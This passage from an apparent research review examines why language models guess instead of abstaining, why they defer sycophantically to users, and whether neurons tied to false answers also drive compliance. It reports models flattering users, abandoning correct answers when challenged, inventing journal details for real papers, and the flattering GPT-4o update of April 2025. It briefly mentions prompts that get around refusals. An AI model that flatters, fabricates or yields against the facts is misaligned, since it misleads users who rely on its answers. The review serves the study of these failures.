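| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues themselves applied the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to each model's stated confidence. All ten models would have scored better this way, but still below zero, because they were overconfident, some of them grossly.

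Overconfidence therefore explains part of the problem. A candidate who sincerely feels 95% sure is right to answer at a penalty of 10, where the threshold is 91%. But overconfidence doesn't explain the behaviour of GPT-5-nano, whose average stated confidence was far below all of these thresholds. That model's decisions agreed with the rule on only 19% of questions. Instructing the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer barely changed their behaviour.

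As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a model may not act on the confidence it states. Answering might be consistent with a much higher internal confidence, but that confidence would have to be above 99% on nearly every question to justify answering at a penalty of 100, and most of the models usually got these questions wrong.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate science, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for a wrong answer. They told the models to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong. At the lower penalties, a model that is right nine times in ten should usually answer. But at a penalty of 100, answering everything with a 10% error rate earns an average of −9.1 points per question, against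 0 for answering nothing. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better and were sometimes among the least responsive to the penalties.

Someone who thinks models bluff could object that the points in a prompt aren't real, since nobody deducts anything from the model, whereas exam marks matter to a student. Only the rewards in training ever counted, and training is over. This may well be true, but it gives up the bluffing claim, since a model that guesses because of past rewards and doesn't respond to the current ones is acting out of habit.

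### One added line against a higher threshold

A penalty could also have no effect simply because the model has no clear way to abstain. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated whether models had a clear way to abstain from how abstaining was scored. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, from different stages of post-training in four model families, on 500 short factual questions. Moon used wording proposed by Kalai and his co-workers, which tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below, say, 75%, and states that abstaining earns 75% credit. Half of the prompts had an extra line asking the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

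| Average abstention rate | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when they should have been more cautious.

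Abstention had little room to rise with the line, since it was already at 93%, but it also didn't rise without the line, where it had plenty of room. Moon also tested eight other models, with up to 32 billion weights. Some of them abstained on only about 40 to 65% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold raised that by at most a few percentage points.

For the prompts without the line, individual decisions rule out the possibility that the models obeyed the rule perfectly but were rarely even 50% confident in an answer. A model that followed the rule and had fixed beliefs would not decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. The 12 models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one of them did it on 40%.

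Moon then removed the need for self-knowledge by showing each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, repeating the scoring rule, and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt posed the same choice in the abstract, without a question. Two of the other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold fairly well when they were given the probability (0.46 and 0.31). But when they had to decide about their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points. This suggests that some models can do something like comparing a probability with the threshold, but don't do it when answering.

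Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. The abstention rate was 24% when the rule was expressed as point penalties, 35% with one paraphrase and 10% with another. It was 55% with a line that merely permitted abstaining and stated no threshold.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, saw a similar pattern in commercial models. They took multiple-choice mathematics questions that each model had reliably solved and removed the correct option, so that the only good reply was to abstain. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13.1% of the time when the penalty was half a point, 12.8% when it was one point and 13.2% when it was two. Warning it that there might be no valid option had a much bigger effect, cutting wrong choices from 23.5% to 12.8%. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the warning cut them from 31.2% to 9.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 still chose a wrong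 option on 19.4% of questions when given the warning.

The flat response to penalties is weaker evidence than it looks. A right answer was worth 4 points in this test, so the confidence needed to break even by answering was only 11% at the lowest penalty and 33% at the highest. A rational candidate who was fairly sure that one of the options was right, or fairly sure that none was, would have behaved the same way at every penalty level.

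### Models that did abstain more

The evidence for the bluffing claim is stronger in larger models. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90%. They report that the models abstained more at higher thresholds in every case but one. The models also scored better when the prompt stated the scoring rule. Under a penalty equivalent to 1 point, Grok 4 averaged 0.02 without the rule and 0.22 with it, and GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18.

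But the adjustment was too small. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored worse than if they had always abstained. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and they could be right, because a model that applied the threshold correctly but overestimated its chance of being right would get such scores. Or the models' confidence may have been reasonable and they only partly followed the rule. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

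Kumaran and colleagues, whose steering experiments showed that confidence affects abstention, also varied the threshold. They told GPT-4o to answer a multiple-choice question only if it was more than T% confident, with T going from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Abstention rose with T, and the threshold had about as much influence on it as the model's confidence did. From the fitted model, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

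T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. For a model that followed the instruction exactly, T₅₀ would equal its confidence. At 80% confidence GPT-4o's was about 46%, so it would often decline to answer even when the instruction clearly permitted it. The formula puts T₅₀ below the model's confidence at every level from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o adjusted to the threshold, but its mistake was excessive caution, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a bluffer.

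The prompt's wording mattered here as well. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention when the threshold was 100%. Their result for Gemma therefore shows that the model can adjust to a threshold, but not that it usually does.

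In both of these studies the prompt told the model when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues didn't mention points, and abstaining meant asking a better-informed model for advice. An assistant trained to follow instructions could comply without caring about the score. Wang and her co-workers stated only the penalty for an error and left the model to work out what to do. That is closer to what an exam candidate faces, and it produced the weakest response. The difference in wording may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, but not all of it, because Moon's small models received the same kind of explicit threshold as the four frontier models and didn't respond to it. On a version of SimpleQA, none of the four finished models that Moon tested abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. So the ability to adjust probably depends on the model too, and stronger models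 may well be better at it.

Moon also cites an intermediate result from Wu and colleagues (2025). The leading models they tested declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximised their score. The models made better choices when the prompt presented the decision whether to answer separately from the question itself.

Newer models do become more cautious as stakes rise in at least one setting. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) estimates each model's risk premium, the share of a gamble's expected value that the model would give up to avoid the risk, for gambles worth between $10 and $10 million. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at the highest. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, and its premium reached about 8%. Two smaller or older open models, Qwen3 8B and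 Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. People also become more cautious as stakes rise, and the researchers suggest that the stronger models may be reproducing this pattern from their training data.

These results are weak evidence that the models abstain more on factual questions when wrong answers carry heavy penalties. In a gamble the odds are given, so the model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge. Moon's results show that a model's handling of an abstract choice can be a poor predictor of its decisions on real questions. Still, the 2025 finding that models' responses barely changed with the penalty deserves less weight in forecasts of how the newest models will behave.

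### Changing the habit by training

If guessing is a trained habit, changing the reward during training should change it. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They trained several copies in nearly the same way but set the penalty for a wrong answer at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 points.

The copy with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle. The same approach worked less cleanly on competition mathematics with a somewhat larger model. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstention from almost nothing to 34%.

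This is the most direct evidence for the training claim, because the researchers controlled the reward instead of inferring it from benchmarks. Evidence from ordinary training also supports the claim. Mohamadi and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that models abstain less after training that rewards only right answers. One is AbstentionBench (Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline questions with missing information or false premises. Models can fail to abstain even when their written reasoning includes statements of uncertainty.

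Each copy had learned one policy, suited to one penalty. The copy trained without a penalty earned 0.84 points per puzzle when wrong answers weren't penalised. When the penalty was 20 points, it earned −2.36, while the copy trained with a penalty of 10 earned 0.56. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on varying penalties, stated in its prompts, to see if it would learn to respond to them. It adjusted in the right direction, but weakly, and didn't match the specialised copies.

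Moon had similar trouble with a 7-billion-weight model trained on thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" at a threshold of 75% raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to over 90%. When trained on four thresholds instead of two, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%), but the request for brevity still made it much less cautious. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, rewarded Qwen3-14B according to the threshold stated in each prompt and found no consistent gain, although they trained on only 504 questions.

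Terven and colleagues got better results by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate scorer to estimate whether each answer was right. The system then showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. Compared with a simpler filter based on the model's own judgement, this raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. However, the scorer's estimates did not carry over to a second set of questions, where the system did worse than always abstaining.

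### Forecasting with the exam analogy

The exam analogy predicts well what a model does when nobody mentions abstaining. Moon's models declined 4% of questions in that condition, about what one would expect from candidates in an exam without penalties. The analogy also helps predict what a model does when told to guess. When Kalai and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini never to abstain, the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its earlier answers stayed much the same, only about one in eleven of the new ones was right, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

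The exam analogy is poor at predicting how models respond when the penalty for a wrong answer changes. For the models in RiskEval and in Moon's study, predicting no change in behavior would have been more accurate than predicting the response of a rational exam candidate. For the four frontier models of early 2026, the rational-candidate prediction gets the direction of the change right but overstates its size, if we assume the models' confidence is roughly accurate. We could keep the motive by adding that the model wants to look knowledgeable and doesn't care about points, but then the stated penalty would not affect the forecast, and our only reason to predict that the model will answer would be that it usually does.

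A forecaster would do better to check whether the prompt offers abstaining as a definite reply. Naming the reply "I don't know" will probably do more to make a model abstain than a warning about penalties for mistakes. However, it can also make models withhold many answers they would have got right. Moon's models answered fewer than one question in ten once the prompt named the abstaining reply, although they got between 35 and 61% right when they had to answer everything.

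## Agreeing with the user: errors that a wish to please predicts

Telling a model what the user thinks can change its answers a lot, whereas telling it that wrong answers lose points often changes them very little. If a model is eager to please, it should get the same question wrong more often when the user voices a false belief, objects to a correct answer or seems to need comfort. This is the best prediction we can get from attributing a motive. It specifies in advance when errors should increase and, if the user has voiced a belief, which wrong answer to expect. The rarity of a fact or the familiarity of a name can't predict these extra errors, because the question stays the same.

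### Four tests from 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested this on five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Their comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions were kinder when the user claimed to like the text and harsher when the user claimed to dislike it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2. The assistants also tended to repeat users' mistakes. For example, one that could correctly name John Donne as the author of a poem still discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user said it was hers.

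A wish to please correctly predicts the direction of all four results. Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in human ratings. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model that predicted which answer the rater had preferred. Other things being equal, raters preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, and matching those beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

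Developers usually train an assistant to score well on a preference model, a second network that learns to predict raters' choices. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher in 45% of cases.

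So "ratings rewarded agreement" became the main alternative explanation to "it wants to please", but it was never complete. Only some forms of sycophancy grew while Claude 2 was learning from the preference model. The model was also already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

### Agreement in newer models

How often a model agrees is a poor measure of sycophancy, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that called for a challenge. Across 14 models, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Assuming that language models in general want to please would have led to a very bad forecast for at least one end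 of that range.

A wish to please better predicts how a single model's agreement varies with the user. The average rate of agreement was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 6.97 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Extra text alone doesn't explain the increase, because a profile of somebody else had little effect and a long conversation about mathematics and science lowered the rate by 1.45 points.

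The study used synthetic users and messages designed to draw out agreement, so the comparisons between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

### Models trained to sound warm

Researchers studying sycophancy usually change the prompt, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation. They told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and the facts the same, and checked a sample of 50. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, a Mistral, a Qwen and GPT-4o.

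Next they asked the original and warm versions the same 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common falsehoods, 500 from medical exams and 125 about conspiracy theories. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the model and the type of question. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
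|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. (In the regression behind the last row, the gap for the question alone was 6.8 points.)

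Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' replies were shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the gap in error rates from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When the researchers instructed three models to be warm instead of retraining them, errors also tended to rise, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

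The effects of users' sadness and false beliefs are what we would expect from a friend who puts comfort before accuracy. But more than half of the extra errors remained when the user expressed neither a feeling nor an opinion. The increase was largest on the medical exam questions, at 8.6 points, and there is no reason to think a wrong diagnosis pleases anyone more than the right one. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) has a similar example, in which the user hadn't claimed to believe that coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models dismiss the idea, whereas a warmer one might call coughing an interesting response to a heart attack.

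The motive is also a poor guide to which emotions matter. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness to the model made no significant difference to the gap, although a people-pleaser might well be more careful not to contradict an angry user than a sad one.

Ibrahim and colleagues had based their own forecast on the training text. People who write warmly also tend to soften hard truths and avoid contradicting others, so a model trained to write more warmly may learn to do the same. This explanation relies on the motives of the people who wrote the text and doesn't require the model to have any wish. It also doesn't require ratings, which the warmth training didn't use. Like the wish to please, it fits the errors about users' false beliefs better than the errors on plain medical questions.

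### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

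OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked good alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks users' feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because the changes were released together, we can't tell from this episode how much the new signal contributed.

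Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it decided to trust the users over the testers, which it now considers the wrong decision.

The motive explanation came after the behaviour was already public. The day before OpenAI withdrew the update, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it" (Fortune, 2025).

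Somebody who believed a week earlier that GPT-4o wanted approval would have expected flattery from both the old version and the new one, and so would have had no reason to single out this update. The warning sign was a change in training, the new reward signal. But OpenAI's staff knew about the signal, had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and released the update anyway.

Thinking about motives could have helped them more in reading the test results. If a model might be seeking approval, high approval is no evidence that its answers are good. They might also have asked how such a model would treat a user who was angry or about to do something rash, which tests of mathematics and coding don't cover. Thinking carefully about training raises the same doubt about the user trial, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as part of the reward and as one of its measures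 in such trials. Either approach would have been enough, but thinking about motives is easier for someone who doesn't know how the company computes its rewards.

### Real papers in invented journals

Users can also ask for something that the facts don't allow. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The journal requirement was deliberately hard to meet, because much of the best-known work in these fields appeared at conferences. Niimi ran each model with step-by-step reasoning on, and again with it off or at a minimum. Twenty students then looked up every reference.

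| Share of references | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| No such paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these problems | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

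A reasoning model cited "Autoformer", a well-known forecasting paper, as an article in a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, although it appeared at a conference, and made up issue and page numbers to match. Niimi describes this as a possible "constraint-based sycophancy", in which looking compliant takes priority over the facts.

The reasoning models look better in the last row, which is calculated by subtraction, than in that description. Most of the drop in references that broke the condition was matched by a rise in references that met it. Still, false journal details roughly doubled in both models. Inventions doubled in Gemini, but the smaller rise in GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

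A wish to please doesn't predict the difference between the columns. The user wanted journal articles every time, yet without reasoning, two thirds to three quarters of the models' references didn't match that wish. If we added that a model has to detect a wish before it can satisfy it, and that reasoning helps it do so, most of the forecast would depend on the reasoning setting and very little on the motive.

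Niimi's prompt also required the models to fill in every field, including the journal's name, and forbade any explanation, so they had no honest way to avoid naming a journal. A habit of completing forms would produce the same false entries as a wish to satisfy the user. To test which explanation is right, one could tell the models that conference papers are equally welcome but keep the "journal" field in the form. The false entries should become rarer if they came from a wish to satisfy the user, but persist if they came from filling in the form. It is also uncertain how many of these facts the models knew, because Niimi inferred their knowledge from how often other papers cite a work and didn't ask them where each one had appeared.

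### When the user's opinion is evidence

A model that changes its answer after hearing the user's opinion may be doing something reasonable, because people's opinions carry information. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that users who volunteer an answer are right with probability r. If the user says B, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of A = old odds of A × (1 − r)/r

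If r is 70%, a model that was 90% sure of A should drop to 79% and keep its answer, while one that was only 60% sure should drop to 39% and switch to B. That switch would look exactly like flattery, and a test of sycophancy would count it as a failure if A was correct. The warning sign is a model that gives way when it has good reason to be sure. Sharma and colleagues saw this in assistants that, when challenged, often abandoned correct answers in which they had stated high confidence.

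In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) compared how a user's opinion and a stranger's affected models' estimates, in order to separate flattery from updating. They asked models to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a negotiation would end in a particular way or that an action was morally acceptable. In one version nobody gave an opinion, in another a named third person believed that the outcome would happen, and in the last the user did. They measured the shifts in the estimates on the logit scale.

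| Model | Shift when a third person believes it | Further shift when the user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The user's opinion influenced every model somewhat more than a stranger's did, as a wish to please predicts. The difference was slight for GPT-4o mini. A stranger's opinion would move its estimate from 50% to 58%, and the user's would move it to 60%, so about four fifths of its apparent deference to the user would also occur with a stranger's opinion. The small Llama model moved towards the opinion only when it was the user's. The comparison is imperfect because a user who mentions only one person's view may be hinting at agreement with it.

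Atwell and colleagues also compared each of a model's estimates with the value that Bayes' rule gives from its other estimates. The user's opinion usually increased the error when the model had overreacted to the evidence, and nearly always reduced it when the model had underreacted. They regard that improvement as accidental, because a push in the right direction reduces the error whatever the reason for the push.

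Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar comparison on four much stronger models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The models often adopted the wrong option when the claim came from the user, but far more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. The higher a source's stated accuracy, the more often they adopted it. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

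A model that mainly wanted to please its user would not side with a textbook against that user. The user did sway the models more than an unspecified third party making the same unsupported claim, so the models still showed some special deference to the user. But a forecaster who expected any claim in the prompt to sway these models in proportion to how well supported it looked would have predicted more of the results than one who expected them to side with the user.

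Models can also change their answers when nobody has expressed an opinion. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues found that harmless changes to the prompt made models miss questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Some of the changes that follow a user's opinion therefore have nothing to do with that opinion, and a test without a neutral rewording for comparison will count them as sycophancy.

Some models make the opposite error and resist corrections they should accept. Shapira and colleagues gave models a mixture of questions, including an equal share that the models had initially got wrong and that came with a claim for the right answer. Overall, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Opus 5 also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, and resisted them even when they were right. Judging the models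 only on the user's false claims would hide this resistance and make Opus 5 look like the more honest model.

The same thing happened when the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy within individual models. Their instructions warned only about deferring to the user, but they also made the models less willing to accept claims from reliable sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models). In two small open models, removing weights that supported sycophancy also made the models update less on credible sources. If the models had simply wanted to please, discouraging them from pleasing the user should not have reduced their trust in textbooks.

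### Where the two forecasts differ

"It wants to please" and "ratings rewarded agreement" often predict the same errors. For example, both predict more agreement with users who seem closed to disagreement, because raters also had a stronger preference for validating replies in those conversations. To choose between the two explanations, we need cases where the rewarded reply differs from the one the user wants.

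Raters' preference for agreeable replies varies a good deal between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of human preferences and calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right, so raters were partly rewarding accuracy. For false claims about moral and personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

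If ratings cause sycophancy, a model trained on Chatbot Arena should side with users who are in the wrong in a quarrel more often than one trained on Community Alignment. A general wish to please gives no reason to expect this difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a related experiment in which an automated judge supplied the rewards, but they didn't train models on the three collections to test this prediction.

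Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on scores from another model that followed a written rubric. Each rubric emphasised a value such as supportiveness or empathy, and a paired rubric emphasised its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training, inappropriate agreement was higher under the emphasised value in all 20 pairs, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. The largest gap was 6 points, for supportiveness. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. With 20 values picked at random, inappropriate agreement was higher under the emphasised value in some pairs and lower in others. One would have to read the rubric to predict the direction, because knowing only that the developers had rewarded something pleasant-sounding wouldn't be enough.

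If models agree with users out of a wish to please, they should also stop when the user will never see the answer, whereas a trained habit should persist. Shapira and colleagues told the models that only factual accuracy counted. They also told them either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same influence either way. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information when it mattered.

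This is good evidence that approval-seeking did not cause these particular errors, but it is consistent with both a trained habit and ordinary updating. The third-party results favour updating, because rewarding agreement with the user doesn't explain why a model would also agree with a lookup tool. But the questions all had factual answers, and praise for a user's bad poem may have a different cause. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the weights behind factual deference also produce flattering feedback. A model that wants to please might still praise the poem to its author and criticise it to a private grader.

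## Whether invention and flattery share one internal cause

People use "eager to please" to explain both made-up references and false agreement. If a single motive caused both, changing the part of a model that produces one should also change the other. Researchers can test this directly by strengthening or weakening parts of a model and counting each kind of error.

### Neurons that predict false answers

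In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for single neurons that signal a false answer. A neuron here is one number in the wide middle stage of an MLP sublayer. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest of their six models, has about 350,000.

They asked each model trivia questions ten times over. They kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, leaving out those where it said "I don't know". Then they measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer itself:

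contribution of neuron j = (size of what neuron j adds to the MLP's output) / (size of the whole output)

A logistic regression, serving as a linear probe for false answers, gave each neuron's contribution a weight θ. The fit minimised

prediction error + λ × Σ|θⱼ|

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so the regression sets nearly all weights to zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons left with positive weights H-neurons. H-neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, and Gemma-3-4B had about 35 of them.

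The table shows how often a detector built on the selected neurons classified answers correctly, compared with one built on the same number of random neurons. The last two columns are for questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures a made-up medicine.

| Model | Trivia, selected | Trivia, random | Invented things, selected | Invented things, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
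| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

The detectors also worked on biomedical questions, although they were trained only on trivia. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the selected neurons did worse than random ones on questions about invented things. A question about a made-up medicine is the clearest test of invention because there is no fact to misremember, so the neurons in that model can't be a general signal that it is making something up.

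### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues suggest that these neurons drive over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response would be false or unsafe. They compare this to people lying because the lie is socially desirable. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user expects one, and the same neurons should make it give in to users in other ways.

To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 and ran four tests. The first used questions with false premises, such as one about the feathers of cats. The second supplied a passage containing false information, such as a claim about Marie Curie. In the third, the user objected to a correct answer. The fourth used prompts designed to get around a model's refusal to give harmful information. In general, the models complied more often as the neurons' activity increased.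 The rate rose by about 3 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones, or roughly 7 to 9 points over the whole range.

This is the best evidence for a shared cause, because neurons chosen only for predicting false trivia answers also affected flattery and harmful compliance. The effect is hard to explain by damage alone, since turning the neurons down generally made the models less compliant, and there is no obvious reason damage would do that. Strong scaling may still do damage. Compliance sometimes dipped at intermediate factors, and Gemma-3-4B gave in to objections more often at first, then less often as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues think such large factors may push the model into states it never normally enters. They don't describe scaling random neurons by the same amounts, which would have shown how much of the change would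 result from any similar disturbance.

Even if the neurons do have these effects, "over-compliance" may be the wrong name for them. The regression compared right answers with wrong ones and included no abstentions. Both kinds of answer comply with the request, and they differ in whether the model had the fact. So the neurons may be more active when recall is weak. A model with weaker recall would miss false premises, rely more on the passage in front of it and give up correct answers under pressure, even if it had no tendency to comply. (In the test with the false passage, the prompt asked for an answer based on the passage, so following it was reasonable.) Weak recall doesn't explain the results on harmful requests, though, which favour the compliance reading.

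The neurons' origin is also evidence against explaining the errors by a wish learned from users. When Gao and colleagues applied the same detectors to the base versions of the six models, the detectors still ranked false answers above true ones better than chance in all of them. In most of the models, post-training had changed these neurons less than the average neuron. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tendency comes from predicting text, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true. This explanation by training makes the comparison with socially motivated lying unnecessary.

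### What later studies found

If the neurons cause invention, turning them off should reduce it. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this in three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using 200 new questions in each of six fields. The neurons predicted errors but didn't control them. Turning them off changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by less than 0.1 points. Neither change was distinguishable from chance.

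If both findings hold, the neurons affect agreement but not factual errors, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a shared cause. But Vaddi and Vaddi selected their own neurons separately for each field and didn't test agreement, so the two studies may have examined different neurons.

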